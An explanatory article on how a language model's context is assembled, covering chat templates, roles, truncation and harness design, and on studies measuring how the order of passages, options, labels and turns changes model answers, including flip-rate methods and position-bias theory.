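# How turn order, truncation and source labels in the context change what a language model does

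## How a model's context is put together

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further on conversations so that it continues them with useful replies. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude show the user a chat between two parties, but the model receives one long sequence, called the context, which it reads before writing each reply.

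Software assembles a model's context. It puts messages in order, marks who spoke, adds instructions and documents that the user never typed, and leaves things out when the context grows too long. A model given the same facts and the same request can answer differently if the software arranges them differently.

### Tokens, the window and the missing memory

The sequence is made up of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, and puts the US Declaration of Independence at 1,695 tokens. Which token a word becomes can depend on details that a human reader would overlook. In OpenAI's example, "red" in the middle of a sentence is token 2266, while "Red" at the start of one is token 7738. The model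 receives these as separate inputs and can learn the connection between them only through training.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. The window has to hold the reply as well as the input, because the model writes one token at a time and reads back what it has written so far. If a model reasons before it answers, OpenAI counts the reasoning toward the window too. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists Claude models with windows of either 200,000 or a million tokens.

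The model keeps nothing between calls. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that by default they must send the full conversation every time. (An API is the interface through which other software calls the model.) If a user gives her name in her first message and asks for it in her tenth, the model can answer only because its input includes that first message again. Both companies also offer to store the history on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it. The model still receives that history as input on each call, and OpenAI bills for all of its tokens.

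The harness is the software that assembles the context and carries out the model's tool calls, which are requests to run a program such as a web search or a shell command. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the user types a request, the harness builds a context around it and calls the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to everything it sent before, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message. A single request can take hundreds of rounds, each with a longer context than the one before.

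### From a list of messages to one sequence

The harness stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a text and a role, which is the speaker category under which the harness sends the message. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, uses five roles: system for messages that OpenAI adds, developer for those from whoever built the application, user for those from the user, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for the output of programs. Most people call the content of OpenAI's developer message the system prompt, and in Anthropic's API the application builder writes it under the system role. Model developers train models to give some roles more weight than others when instructions conflict.

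A message's role may not match its author. OpenAI defines the user role as holding what end users send, but also as "a catch-all" for other data the model needs. For example, before the user's first request, the Codex harness inserts a user-role message that gives the current folder and the type of shell, and often another with instructions gathered from several files. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also let developers send "assistant" messages that the model never produced, and once in the list, these have the same form as real ones.

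Retrieved passages have no role of their own. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents, such as a company's manuals or the web, for passages relevant to the question, and the harness adds them to the context. If the model requested the search, the passages usually come back in a tool message. If the harness started the search itself, it may put them in a user message or among the developer's instructions.

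The model cannot take a list as input, so a chat template, which is a fixed format, turns the list into a single token sequence with markers for each speaker. OpenAI (2025) published one such format, called harmony, for its gpt-oss models. Each harmony message consists of an opening marker (token 200006), the name of the role, a marker that ends this header (200008), the text, and a closing marker (200007). The markers are numbered tokens like any others. For a tool result, the name of the tool replaces the role. After the last message, the template adds another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model writes its reply from there.

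Without that unfinished ending, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running models. The guide also compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models built from the same base model but with different markers. Mistral's template puts a marker on either side of each user message and has no speaker tag for the replies, while Zephyr's puts a speaker tag in front of every message. Either model performs drastically worse when given the wrong markers. They work only because each model was trained on conversations in its own format and learned what tends to follow the markers.

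### One conversation, two views

Suppose a shop has a chat assistant on its website. A customer writes that she bought a kettle on 2 May and has used it once. The assistant confirms both details and asks what she would like to do. She asks whether she can send it back. The assistant says she can, until 1 June. The customer sees only those four messages.

When the model writes the fourth message, it has read the following sequence from top to bottom, with template markers around every item.

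| What stands in the sequence | Role | Who put it there | On the customer's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's identity and today's date, 20 May | system | the model's developer | no |
| The shop's instructions on tone and on which subjects to discuss | developer | the shop's programmers | no |
| The purchase on 2 May and the single use | user | the customer | yes |
| The confirmation of both, and the question what she would like to do | assistant | the model, in an earlier call; the harness sent it again | yes |
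| A passage from the returns policy: 30 days from purchase, used goods included | user | retrieval software chose it, the harness placed it | no |
| The question whether she can send the kettle back | user | the customer | yes |
| An opening marker and the word "assistant" | assistant | the chat template | no |

The harness could have arranged the same text differently. For example, it could have put the returns passage before the customer's first message, which would leave two messages between the rule and the question it answers.

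The application could also leave the passage where it is and send it as a tool message. Only the header in front of the passage changes, which is a handful of tokens. The header now marks the rule as the output of a program instead of something from the customer's side.

Or it could save room by dropping the oldest turn, the customer's first message. The facts remain in the context because the assistant's reply repeated them, but the customer's own statement of the purchase date is gone.

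The customer's screen looks the same in all these cases, and the right answer is still 1 June.

The content, which is the facts (a purchase date, a single use, a 30-day rule) and the request, stayed fixed. The context structure varied, which includes the order of the pieces, their division into turns, their roles, their labels and what the harness cut. Content and structure cannot be separated perfectly. If the assistant's reply had not repeated the date, dropping the first message would also have removed content, and a different answer would not have been evidence about the effect of structure. Labels also blur the distinction, because a heading such as "From the shop's returns policy" adds words to the context. Those words give a fair reason to trust the passage, so a model that believes a labelled policy page over an anonymous comment is not making a mistake. Labels still count as structure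 because they describe a piece of text and not the kettle.

### Who decides each part

Several parties each control part of the context. The model's developer designs the template, trains the model on it, and may add its own messages. The application builder writes the fixed text and chooses the tools. The harness, which may come from the same builder or another company, determines what each call includes, what it leaves out, and which role each part is given. Retrieval software selects the passages and usually their order. The user controls the wording of their own messages.

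Even the start of a context can come from more than one program. A Codex context begins with a system message, then the tool definitions, then the general instructions. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server sets the order of all three but supplies only the system message, and the harness supplies the rest.

Harness builders arrange the context partly to save computation. A provider can reuse the computation from an earlier call only if the new context begins with exactly the same tokens as the old one. This gives builders a reason to put stable material first and to add updates at the end instead of editing earlier text. For example, when a Codex user moves to another folder during a session, the harness leaves the original message about the folder unchanged and appends a new one. The context then contains two messages about the current folder, and the model has to infer from their order which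 one is current.

Whether a model's earlier reasoning stays in the context depends on the model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tells developers to delete the reasoning behind an answer once the answer is complete, but to keep it during a series of tool calls. Anthropic removes old reasoning from the history on its earlier models and keeps it by default on most of its recent ones. Applications also handle long histories differently. Some chat applications drop the oldest text first. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT favours "the newest and most relevant information". Other harnesses replace the early part of the history with a summary, which is called compaction.

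### In what sense the structure is hidden

The markers, role names and labels in a context are tokens, and the model processes them like any others. The model receives the order of the tokens through their positions, which are supplied along with the tokens, rather than through a separate token.

The structure of the context is hidden from people, especially the user, who did not write most of it and usually cannot see it. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives illustrative figures for a session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types a 45-token request, and none of them appear in the terminal. They include 4,200 tokens of Anthropic's own system prompt, 680 tokens of notes that the model made in earlier sessions, and about 2,120 tokens from instruction files that the user or her colleagues may well have written. The agent then reads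 four files, 6,900 tokens in all, and the user sees one line for each.

Application developers may not see the whole context either. OpenAI notes that they may not know about the system messages it inserts. For several Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, Anthropic's servers add a tag that gives the size of the context window and, after each tool call, another that gives the space left. The newest models do not get these tags.

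The model can generally read the structure of its context, but it can't always detect cuts. If the harness drops the kettle customer's first message, the conversation opens with a reply to a missing message, which is a clue that something was cut. If the harness drops the reply as well, the context looks the same as if the customer had opened by asking whether she could send something back. The model then can't tell that anything is missing unless the harness leaves a note.

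When people judge a model's character from its outputs, such as whether it is honest or easily swayed, they can mistake an effect of how the context was arranged for a trait of the model. A transcript of the visible messages leaves out much of what the model was responding to, and may include "assistant" replies that the model did not write.

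## Measuring an effect of arrangement with the content held fixed

To test whether an arrangement matters, a researcher asks a model the same questions in two contexts that differ in one respect, and compares the answers question by question. In the kettle example, the two contexts might differ only in where the returns passage appears. One customer's case is weak evidence, so the test needs many such cases, preferably with known right answers.

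Comparing accuracy across arrangements can miss the effect. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave 60 public multiple-choice reasoning questions to 41 versions of language models. Each version received every question in four forms: a base form, the options in the same order with their labels shifted, the options in a different order with each keeping its label, and an exact copy of the base form. They translated each chosen label back into the option it stood for, so a change of letter alone did not count as a change of answer.

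Fifty of the questions had an objectively right answer. GPT-4o got 39 of them right both in the base form and after relabelling, but 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong option to another. The change in accuracy is the share of items that improve minus the share that get worse, so equal gains and losses cancel. GPT-4o answered only 31 of the questions correctly in all three forms (base, relabelled and reordered).

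Relabelling may not have caused all 11 changes, because GPT-4o also changed four of its 50 answers when it received the exact copy of the base form, a repetition called a same-input control. Relabelling changed 22% of answers and repetition changed 8%, so the excess is 14 percentage points, or seven questions in 50, although these totals can't be used to identify which seven.

Satla and Nagaraj chose GPT-4o as an illustration after seeing the data, so its figures may not be typical. Across all 60 questions, 18 model versions run at temperature 0 (the setting at which a model should always pick its most probable next token) had an average excess of 6.7 points for relabelling and 8.2 for reordering. Ten versions added later at the same setting averaged 11.8 and 16.6. Thirteen versions run without a temperature setting had an excess of less than one point for either change. These were also different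 models, so the difference can't be attributed to the setting. Still, some models barely react to these two changes on these questions.

### Flip rate and the right baseline

The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes when only the arrangement changes. With more than two arrangements, researchers often count an item as flipped if its answers are not all the same. The effect of order is then estimated as

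excess = FlipRate(permuted) − FlipRate(same input).

A flip rate of this kind grows with the number of orders tried, because an item counts as flipped once any two orders give different answers. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, at random, whatever the order. Two calls disagree on 18% of items (1 − 0.9² − 0.1²), and six calls disagree at least once on 47% (1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶). Flip rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies tried the same number of orders. The control also has to repeat the identical input as many times as there are orders.

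The control is still needed at temperature 0 because answers from hosted models can vary even then. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites earlier work that traced this variation to how many requests a server processes together. The amount of variation differs by task. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times at temperature 0 on 150 tool-calling tasks, and only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks switched between pass and fail. They also made harmless edits to the prompt, such as collapsing spaces or putting neutral labels around the request. These edits moved accuracy by about two points at most, while individual tasks switched in both directions. They put the variation from edits at 11 to 58 times the variation from reruns, but that ratio compares differences on single tasks with differences between whole-run averages,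 which are naturally much smaller. Their data imply that two versions of a prompt disagreed on roughly 0.3% to 4.4% of attempts.

Subtracting the baseline rate of chance flips can reverse a comparison between models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares ordinary language models used as judges with "typed decision models", which almost never change a verdict by chance. The median typed model looks more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven bias tests when measured by plain flip rate, but in only three when measured by excess over chance.

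An exact repeat doesn't show whether a particular change matters or whether any edit would have had the same effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of the answers changed. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance. They recommend a second control, a paraphrase that alters about as many tokens as the edit under study. A test of the heading "From the shop's returns policy" could likewise include an equally long heading that says nothing about the source.

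Yang and colleagues also point out that flip rate is a coarse measure. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same, so the flip rate does not reflect the shift. If a model's developer makes these probabilities available, researchers can compare them directly and detect smaller effects.

### An audit of five kinds of order

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026, *Same Evidence, Different Answer*) measured flip rates for 18 models that read both text and images, six of them closed commercial models and twelve with downloadable weights. Their audit, FACET-PROBE, used 12 datasets and more than 400,000 trials in May 2026. For each item, they sampled six orders of its components and gave every model the same six. The table shows the share of items on which the six answers were not all the same.

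| What changed order | Mean of 18 models | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT 5.5 | Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36% | 11% | 13% | 9% | 79% |
| Evidence passages in one list | 41% | 13% | 24% | 23% | 72% |
| Ranked documents | 26% | 8% | 11% | 26% | 41% |
| Images | 24% | 10% | 13% | 15% | 35% |
| Text and images together | 50% | 25% | 26% | 24% | 84% |
| Mean of the five | 35% | 13% | 17% | 19% | 62% |

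No model was indifferent to order. Gemini-Pro 3.1 was the most stable, with a mean of 13.4%, and the smallest Qwen model the least.

In the image tests, 52 of the 70 items in one dataset and 5 of the 200 in another had a question or options that referred to an image by its position. Reordering the images would have changed the meaning of these items, so Paruchuri and colleagues excluded them.

Across the 18 models, more capable ones tended to flip less, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between estimated ability and mean flip rate. This does not establish a general rule, because many of the models come from the same families and the ability estimates use the same trials as the flip rates. Among the six commercial models, Claude Opus 4.7 was more stable than its ability rank would predict, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less stable.

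These flip rates include chance variation, which can be measured by repeating the same input. At temperature 0, Paruchuri and colleagues ran this control in full only on the two Gemini models, and they report eight combinations of model and dataset. On medical questions with several images, reordering flipped 10% of items for Gemini-Pro 3.1, while repetition flipped 3%. For Gemini-Flash 3, the figures were 14% and 10%. On medical questions with retrieved passages, they were 20% and 11% for Pro, and 21% and 15% for Flash. For answer options in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the excess over repetition made up between 51% and 75% of the flip rate. Order therefore has a real effect in these cases, but a raw flip rate can be twice the excess or more. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, where the control also covered models with downloadable weights, repetition produced nearly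 as many flips as reordering in the Gemini models.

The models were also overconfident. Seven of them saw medical evidence one passage at a time and stated their confidence after each passage. An average confidence of 90% would suggest that a model's answers flip on about 10% of items. The actual flip rates were higher than predicted in this way, by 9 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 62 points for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because confidence applies to a single answer, while a flip can occur anywhere in a series of answers. In the earlier example, a model that repeats its answer 90% of the time still flips on 47% of items over six calls.

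To separate scatter on individual items from a consistent shift, Paruchuri and colleagues fitted an item-response model, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. For a given model, item and order, it sets

log(p / (1 − p)) = α(θ − β − δ − γ).

In the version they used for stability, p is the probability that the model gives its own most common answer to that item. θ is the model's ability, β is the item's difficulty, and α is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. δ is a shift shared by all items in a dataset under the same order number, and γ is a shift specific to one item in one order. The typical size of γ was smallest for answer options (0.09), larger for documents, passages and images (0.10 to 0.15), and largest for mixed text and images (0.27). Except for mixed text and images,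 δ was far smaller than γ, so order mostly helped on some items and hurt on others. The order numbers refer to the six sampled orders, not to positions within them, so a small δ does not rule out a position effect such as a preference for the first option.

When a request clearly called for one tool, reordering the tool descriptions changed the result on none of 200 items for the two Gemini models, but on a harder set of requests it changed more than half. Paruchuri and colleagues also tried reordering dialogue turns, but left those results out of the main audit because accuracy on one benchmark was too low to interpret.

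They also tested remedies on the Gemini models. Asking Gemini-Pro 3.1 to restate the evidence in a standard form before answering cut its flip rate on medical passages from 30% to 18%. The same instruction didn't help on visual mathematics questions, and it made Gemini-Flash 3 slightly less stable on the medical passages. Asking twice and withholding the answer when the two replies disagreed raised accuracy on the remaining items by about two percentage points. However, this doubled the number of queries and left a fifth of the items unanswered.

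The audit's main limits are the narrow same-input control and the small number of orders. It tested six of the 120 possible orders of five components, and testing more could only raise the flip rates. For the mixed text-and-image tests, a language model judged whether answers were equivalent. In a check against known short answers, that method gave flip rates 5 to 11 points higher than direct comparison.

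### Testing paired answers

Because both arrangements use the same items, the standard test for a difference in accuracy, McNemar's test, counts only the items whose result changed. A worked example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares a new method with an old one on 20 problems. Both succeed on seven and both fail on four. The new method also solves eight that the old one got wrong, but fails on one that the old one got right. If neither method were better, each of these nine changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split of eight to one or more uneven, in either direction, would then have a probability of 20/512, or about 4%.

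Pairing reduces the number of items a test needs, since hard items tend to be hard under both conditions and their difficulty cancels out. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, recalculated 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. In the median comparison, a formula for separate samples required 2.15 times as many items as a paired test.

McNemar's test can still miss an effect of arrangement, because it detects whether changes lean in one direction. GPT-4o had five losses and five gains under relabelling, so the test shows no effect. Testing for instability requires comparing changes under relabelling with changes under repetition. GPT-4o changed 11 answers under relabelling and 4 under repetition. McNemar's test can compare these if it treats "the answer changed" as the outcome. The result then depends on how many answers changed both times.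 If none did, a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. If all four that changed on repetition also changed under relabelling, the figure is under 2%. Fifty questions and one repeat are therefore barely enough to establish an excess of 14 percentage points for a single model.

For more complicated measures, researchers use a bootstrap. They draw items at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size, then recalculate the excess. After thousands of draws, the range that contains the middle 95% of results shows how much the estimate depends on which items happened to be in the test. Each draw must keep all answers to an item together. Satla and Nagaraj also kept questions that share a premise together, since these are not independent evidence. In the FACET-PROBE audit, the intervals were about ±8 points with 150 items and ±12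 to 15 with 50.

A study that compares many arrangements will find some differences by chance. *FutureBench* (2026) compares prompt versions on the same 902 items by adoption rate, the share of items on which the model gives a false answer planted in its context. It treats one comparison as the main test and the others as exploratory.

### Factors that usually move together

Moving a multiple-choice option from third place to first usually changes its letter from C to A as well. If the model then chooses it more often, either change could be the reason. Satla and Nagaraj separated the two effects by asking models to choose among four meaningless labels, ZK, MP, RV and QT, in changing orders. One version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, wherever it appeared. Grok 3 chose whichever label came first in all 50, which would have looked like the same preference if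 RV had always come first.

A factorial design extends this to several factors by testing every combination of their settings. For the kettle question, one could place the returns passage early or late, send it in a user or a tool message, and include or omit its heading, which makes eight contexts. Comparing all eight shows each factor's average effect and whether that effect depends on the other factors. For example, the role might matter only when the passage is far from the question. But the number of runs grows quickly. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests 27 combinations of output format, persona and urgency on 164 problems with five models, for a total of 22,140 runs.

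Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, asked models to divide a recommendation between two patients competing for treatment, then added a sentence of social information and asked again, both with and without the model's first answer in the context. In the main runs, the attribute under study, such as being a caregiver, always belonged to Person B, who was also listed second and had the slightly worse prognosis. A mirror condition gave the attribute to Person A instead. This separates the effect of the attribute from the effects of list position and prognosis, but doesn't separate the effect of position from that of prognosis.

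Gibson and colleagues ran each combination 20 times. This suited their main measure, the average shift in probability, because pilot runs varied so little that 20 runs could give the average to within about 1.4 percentage points. A flip rate near 50%, however, would be uncertain by about 22 points either way with 20 runs.

### Replaying a recorded conversation

If a researcher alters one turn and lets a new conversation develop, the later user messages will differ too, so the comparison no longer isolates that turn. According to *ToolTurns* (2026), comparing whole, separately generated dialogues dilutes the effect of an edit because most turns are not edited and the two dialogues also differ by chance.

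Replay starts from a recorded conversation. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) rewrote a single message by a human participant, kept the preceding history fixed, and checked whether the assistant's next reply contained a particular kind of act. The study repeated this on four models and applied McNemar's test to the paired results. Models that already produced the act in most replies had little room to change, so the size of the effect partly reflected each model's starting rate.

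In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Turn Surgery to find which of a model's earlier replies had affected its final answer. They replaced one earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", sent the recorded user messages again, and let the model write new replies.

Li and colleagues tested conversations that had gone badly. Some of those would go better on a second attempt even if nothing changed, so an edited replay could appear to help when the edit had done nothing. As a same-input control, they also replayed 40 conversations unedited, keeping the model's original reply and regenerating everything after it. They also repeated 60 of the strongest edits, and only 43 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) in all three runs, even at temperature 0.

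Replay cannot show how a real user would have responded to the altered reply. If the assistant had asked a useful question instead of guessing, the user might have answered it, but the recorded messages stay the same.

### Other reasons for a changed answer

Edits often change the length of the context. Replacing a long reply with "Acknowledged" removes its content and also brings earlier messages closer to the end. Li and colleagues ran a version that repeated the word until the reply had as many words as the original, and the result was nearly the same. However, the number of tokens still differed substantially, and a long run of one word is also an unusual context.

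Unfinished outputs can look like wrong answers, or hide an effect. In a navigation test by Satla and Nagaraj, about 95% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's attempts with the whole map visible ended because a reply hit the length limit, with or without misleading directions. The directions seemed to make no difference, but because of these cut-offs the test provided almost no evidence about whether the model could resist them. Quadrupling the limit reduced the cut-offs but did not clearly increase the share of first replies that contained a legal move.

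Hosted models can change during a study. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers may alter the software, the hardware or the model itself under a name that is supposed to identify a fixed version, and that outsiders rarely monitor for such changes. If a researcher runs one arrangement in March and the other in April, an update could account for the whole difference in results. Alternating the arrangements within the same period reduces this risk.

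A language model that grades the answers may itself be sensitive to order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the judges' preference for the first answer departed from an even split by between 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 19 (Qwen 3 8B). *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* finds that position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 language models it tested.

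These results are compatible because the judges and measures differ. A judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on equally many has no overall preference for either position, but its verdicts depend on order. A study of arrangement that relies on such a judge should have it grade each pair in both orders, or use answers that a program can check.

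## The order of passages, options and premises within one prompt

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each token in its context and revises these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, with the largest weights on those that match it best. Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, which apply a causal mask that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Later text therefore cannot change an earlier token's vector.

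### Three facts and a question in two orders

One prompt can contain the three facts of the kettle example (bought on 2 May, returns within 30 days, used goods included) and the question of when the customer's right to return the kettle ends.

If the facts come first, the question can't affect how the model processes them. The vectors for "2 May" would be the same if the customer had asked about the kettle's colour. But the question's tokens can attend to all three facts, so their vectors can already combine the date with the rule.

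If the question comes first, the model can process each fact in light of it, so it can treat the date as relevant from the start. But the question's vectors then contain no information from the facts.

The order of the facts matters in the same way. If the date comes before the rule, the vectors for "30 days" can already reflect the deadline of 1 June. If the rule comes first, the model can't work out the deadline until it reaches the date.

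Whatever the order of the prompt, the tokens of the reply can attend to all of it, so the model has all the information it needs. The order changes how much of the processing the model can finish before it starts to answer.

The causal mask alone makes order matter. A transformer without it needs position encodings to take account of order, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains. Most models have both the mask and position encodings. Two kinds of encoding, ALiBi and RoPE, favour recent text. ALiBi lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, and the resulting scores tend to fall with distance.

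### Testing whether the mask is responsible

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 decoder-only models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, reading-comprehension questions with four options. The models got 69.3% right when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came last, about the same as with no passage. The gap was 6 to 7 points on two datasets with short passages and 21 to 25 points on two with longer ones.

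Ok and Lee tested two other explanations: that the second order was merely unfamiliar, and that the models had lost track of the options. Five worked examples, which should have made that order familiar, raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models also repeated the options at least as well in that order as in the better one.

The best evidence that the causal mask contributes to the gap comes from interventions. When Ok and Lee blocked attention from the options to the passage in the better order, with the passage first, accuracy fell to 42.5%. In the worse order, replacing the options' vectors with those from the better order raised accuracy by 6 points, and repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the gap, since reasoning tokens come after both the options and the passage. Models without a causal mask, such as BERT,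 showed almost no gap, but they are also older and differ in many other ways. It is uncertain how much of the gap the mask causes, because each fix closed only part of it and blocking attention lowered accuracy more than the worse order did.

*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proves that the causal mask prevents a model from restoring a shuffled list to its original order in its internal vectors, even when the model is given a description of the shuffle. To turn C, A, B into A, B, C, the model must move A from the second position to the first, but the first position can't receive information from later ones, however many layers the network has.

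The proof covers simplified transformers with only attention layers. Removing the mask or adding blank tokens after the list makes the task possible for these models with two layers. The blank tokens help because they can attend to the whole list. A chat model's reply tokens also come after the list, so the theorem doesn't mean that a chat model cannot sort one.

### Why the beginning and the end have more influence

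Studies of long prompts repeatedly find three patterns: the beginning has more influence (primacy), the end has more influence (recency), and the middle has less. Theoretical work derives all three from the model's architecture.

If each of the three facts is one token, and every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, roughly as in an untrained network, then after one layer the third token's vector contains a third of each fact. After two layers, the shares are 61%, 28% and 11%, because the second token's vector already included some of the first fact. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain bounds on the weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

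Real models do not behave this way, partly because they have residual connections, which add each layer's output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. If each layer in the example keeps half of the old vector and takes half from attention, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle fact has the least influence.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, generalise this calculation. They describe layer t by the matrix

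R = (1 − λ)I + λA,

where A holds the attention weights, I leaves each token unchanged, and λ is the weight of attention in that layer. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives each input token's influence on the last position. They prove that the mask shifts influence towards the beginning, while stronger residual connections and position encodings that favour recent tokens shift it towards the end. All influence eventually collapses onto the first token if the λ values add up to infinity, but not if their sum is finite. In 30 combinations of model and dataset, their calculation came much closer to the measured influence of each token than the version without residual connections, with an average discrepancy of 0.09 instead of 0.62.

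Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, shows that the pattern exists before training. With H layers of equal attention and no residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position x (near 0 at the start, 1 at the end) is

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!.

The predicted curve is flat for one layer and rises steeply towards the start for more than one. Residual connections add a spike at the last token. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network matched the prediction closely, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. The trained network had the same overall shape, with additional spikes at document boundaries.

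Influence and accuracy are different, and Chowdhury does not equate them. Training can teach a model to attend strongly to a relevant passage wherever it is, but it can also produce position effects of its own. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, found that training on long-term retrieval produced primacy, training on short-term retrieval produced recency, and training on both produced a weak middle. By contrast, *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that further training on long texts reduced the weakness that Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B model had 30% to 80% of the way through its input.

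Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, has no causal mask, so its tokens can attend in both directions. According to *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026), it answered perfectly at every position in contexts of up to 4,000 tokens. In longer contexts it did better with text near the response, but text at the beginning had no advantage. This result would be expected if the causal mask causes primacy, although the test used only 30 samples per position.

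### The weak middle in recent models

With *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues made it widely known that models use information in the middle of a prompt less well than information at the start or end. They gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle.

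Li, Li and colleagues (2026, not the Turn Surgery team) ran the same kind of test on newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst of five positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still did slightly better at both ends. With 500 questions per position, gaps of two or three points may be partly chance. The other 19 documents were also chosen at random, which probably made the right one easy to recognise. The advantage of larger models was less consistent in other languages. DeepSeek-V4's gap, for example, was 6.2 points in Arabic. A small gap in accuracy can also hide many changed answers, as the flip rates in the FACET-PROBE audit showed.

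Moving the request itself can have a much larger effect. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long context and filled the rest with other text. The table shows accuracy for the four newest models in the study, with 50 problems per condition.

| Model | Solved problems as filler, 64,000 tokens: end / middle | Unanswered questions as filler, 8,000 tokens: end / middle | Same, with copies in the middle and at the end |
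|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 96% / 98% | 100% / 64% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% / 96% | 100% / 68% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% / 96% | 98% / 78% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% / 68% | 100% / 44% | 100% |

The accuracy of MiMo-v2-Flash, an older model, fell from 96% to 8% at 64,000 tokens when the filler was solved problems, but did not fall when the filler was unrelated encyclopedia and news text. Across the five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a filler question when the target question was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end.

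These models often solved the wrong problem, which is different from failing to find the right one. When a prompt contains dozens of unanswered questions, it is reasonable to guess that the last one is the request. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot fully distinguish interference by the other questions from difficulty using text in the middle of the prompt.

### Answer options, worked examples and premises

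Li and colleagues also put the right option in the same position, A, B, C or D, for every question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by up to 56.9 points depending on the position, and GPT-5.2's by 2.2. On a Chinese version, with step-by-step reasoning and no examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points. The option's letter changed with its position, so these figures combine the effects of both.

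Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that the order of worked examples could greatly change accuracy, and that no single order was best for every model. Newer results from Li and colleagues are less direct evidence about example order, because they added examples without reordering them. Adding five examples raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap between option positions from 1.6 to 10.1 points, but slightly lowered the gaps of DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2.

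The best-known result on premise order comes from *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), by Chen, Chi and colleagues. According to the summary in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), performance fell by more than 30% when the premises were not in the order a proof uses them.

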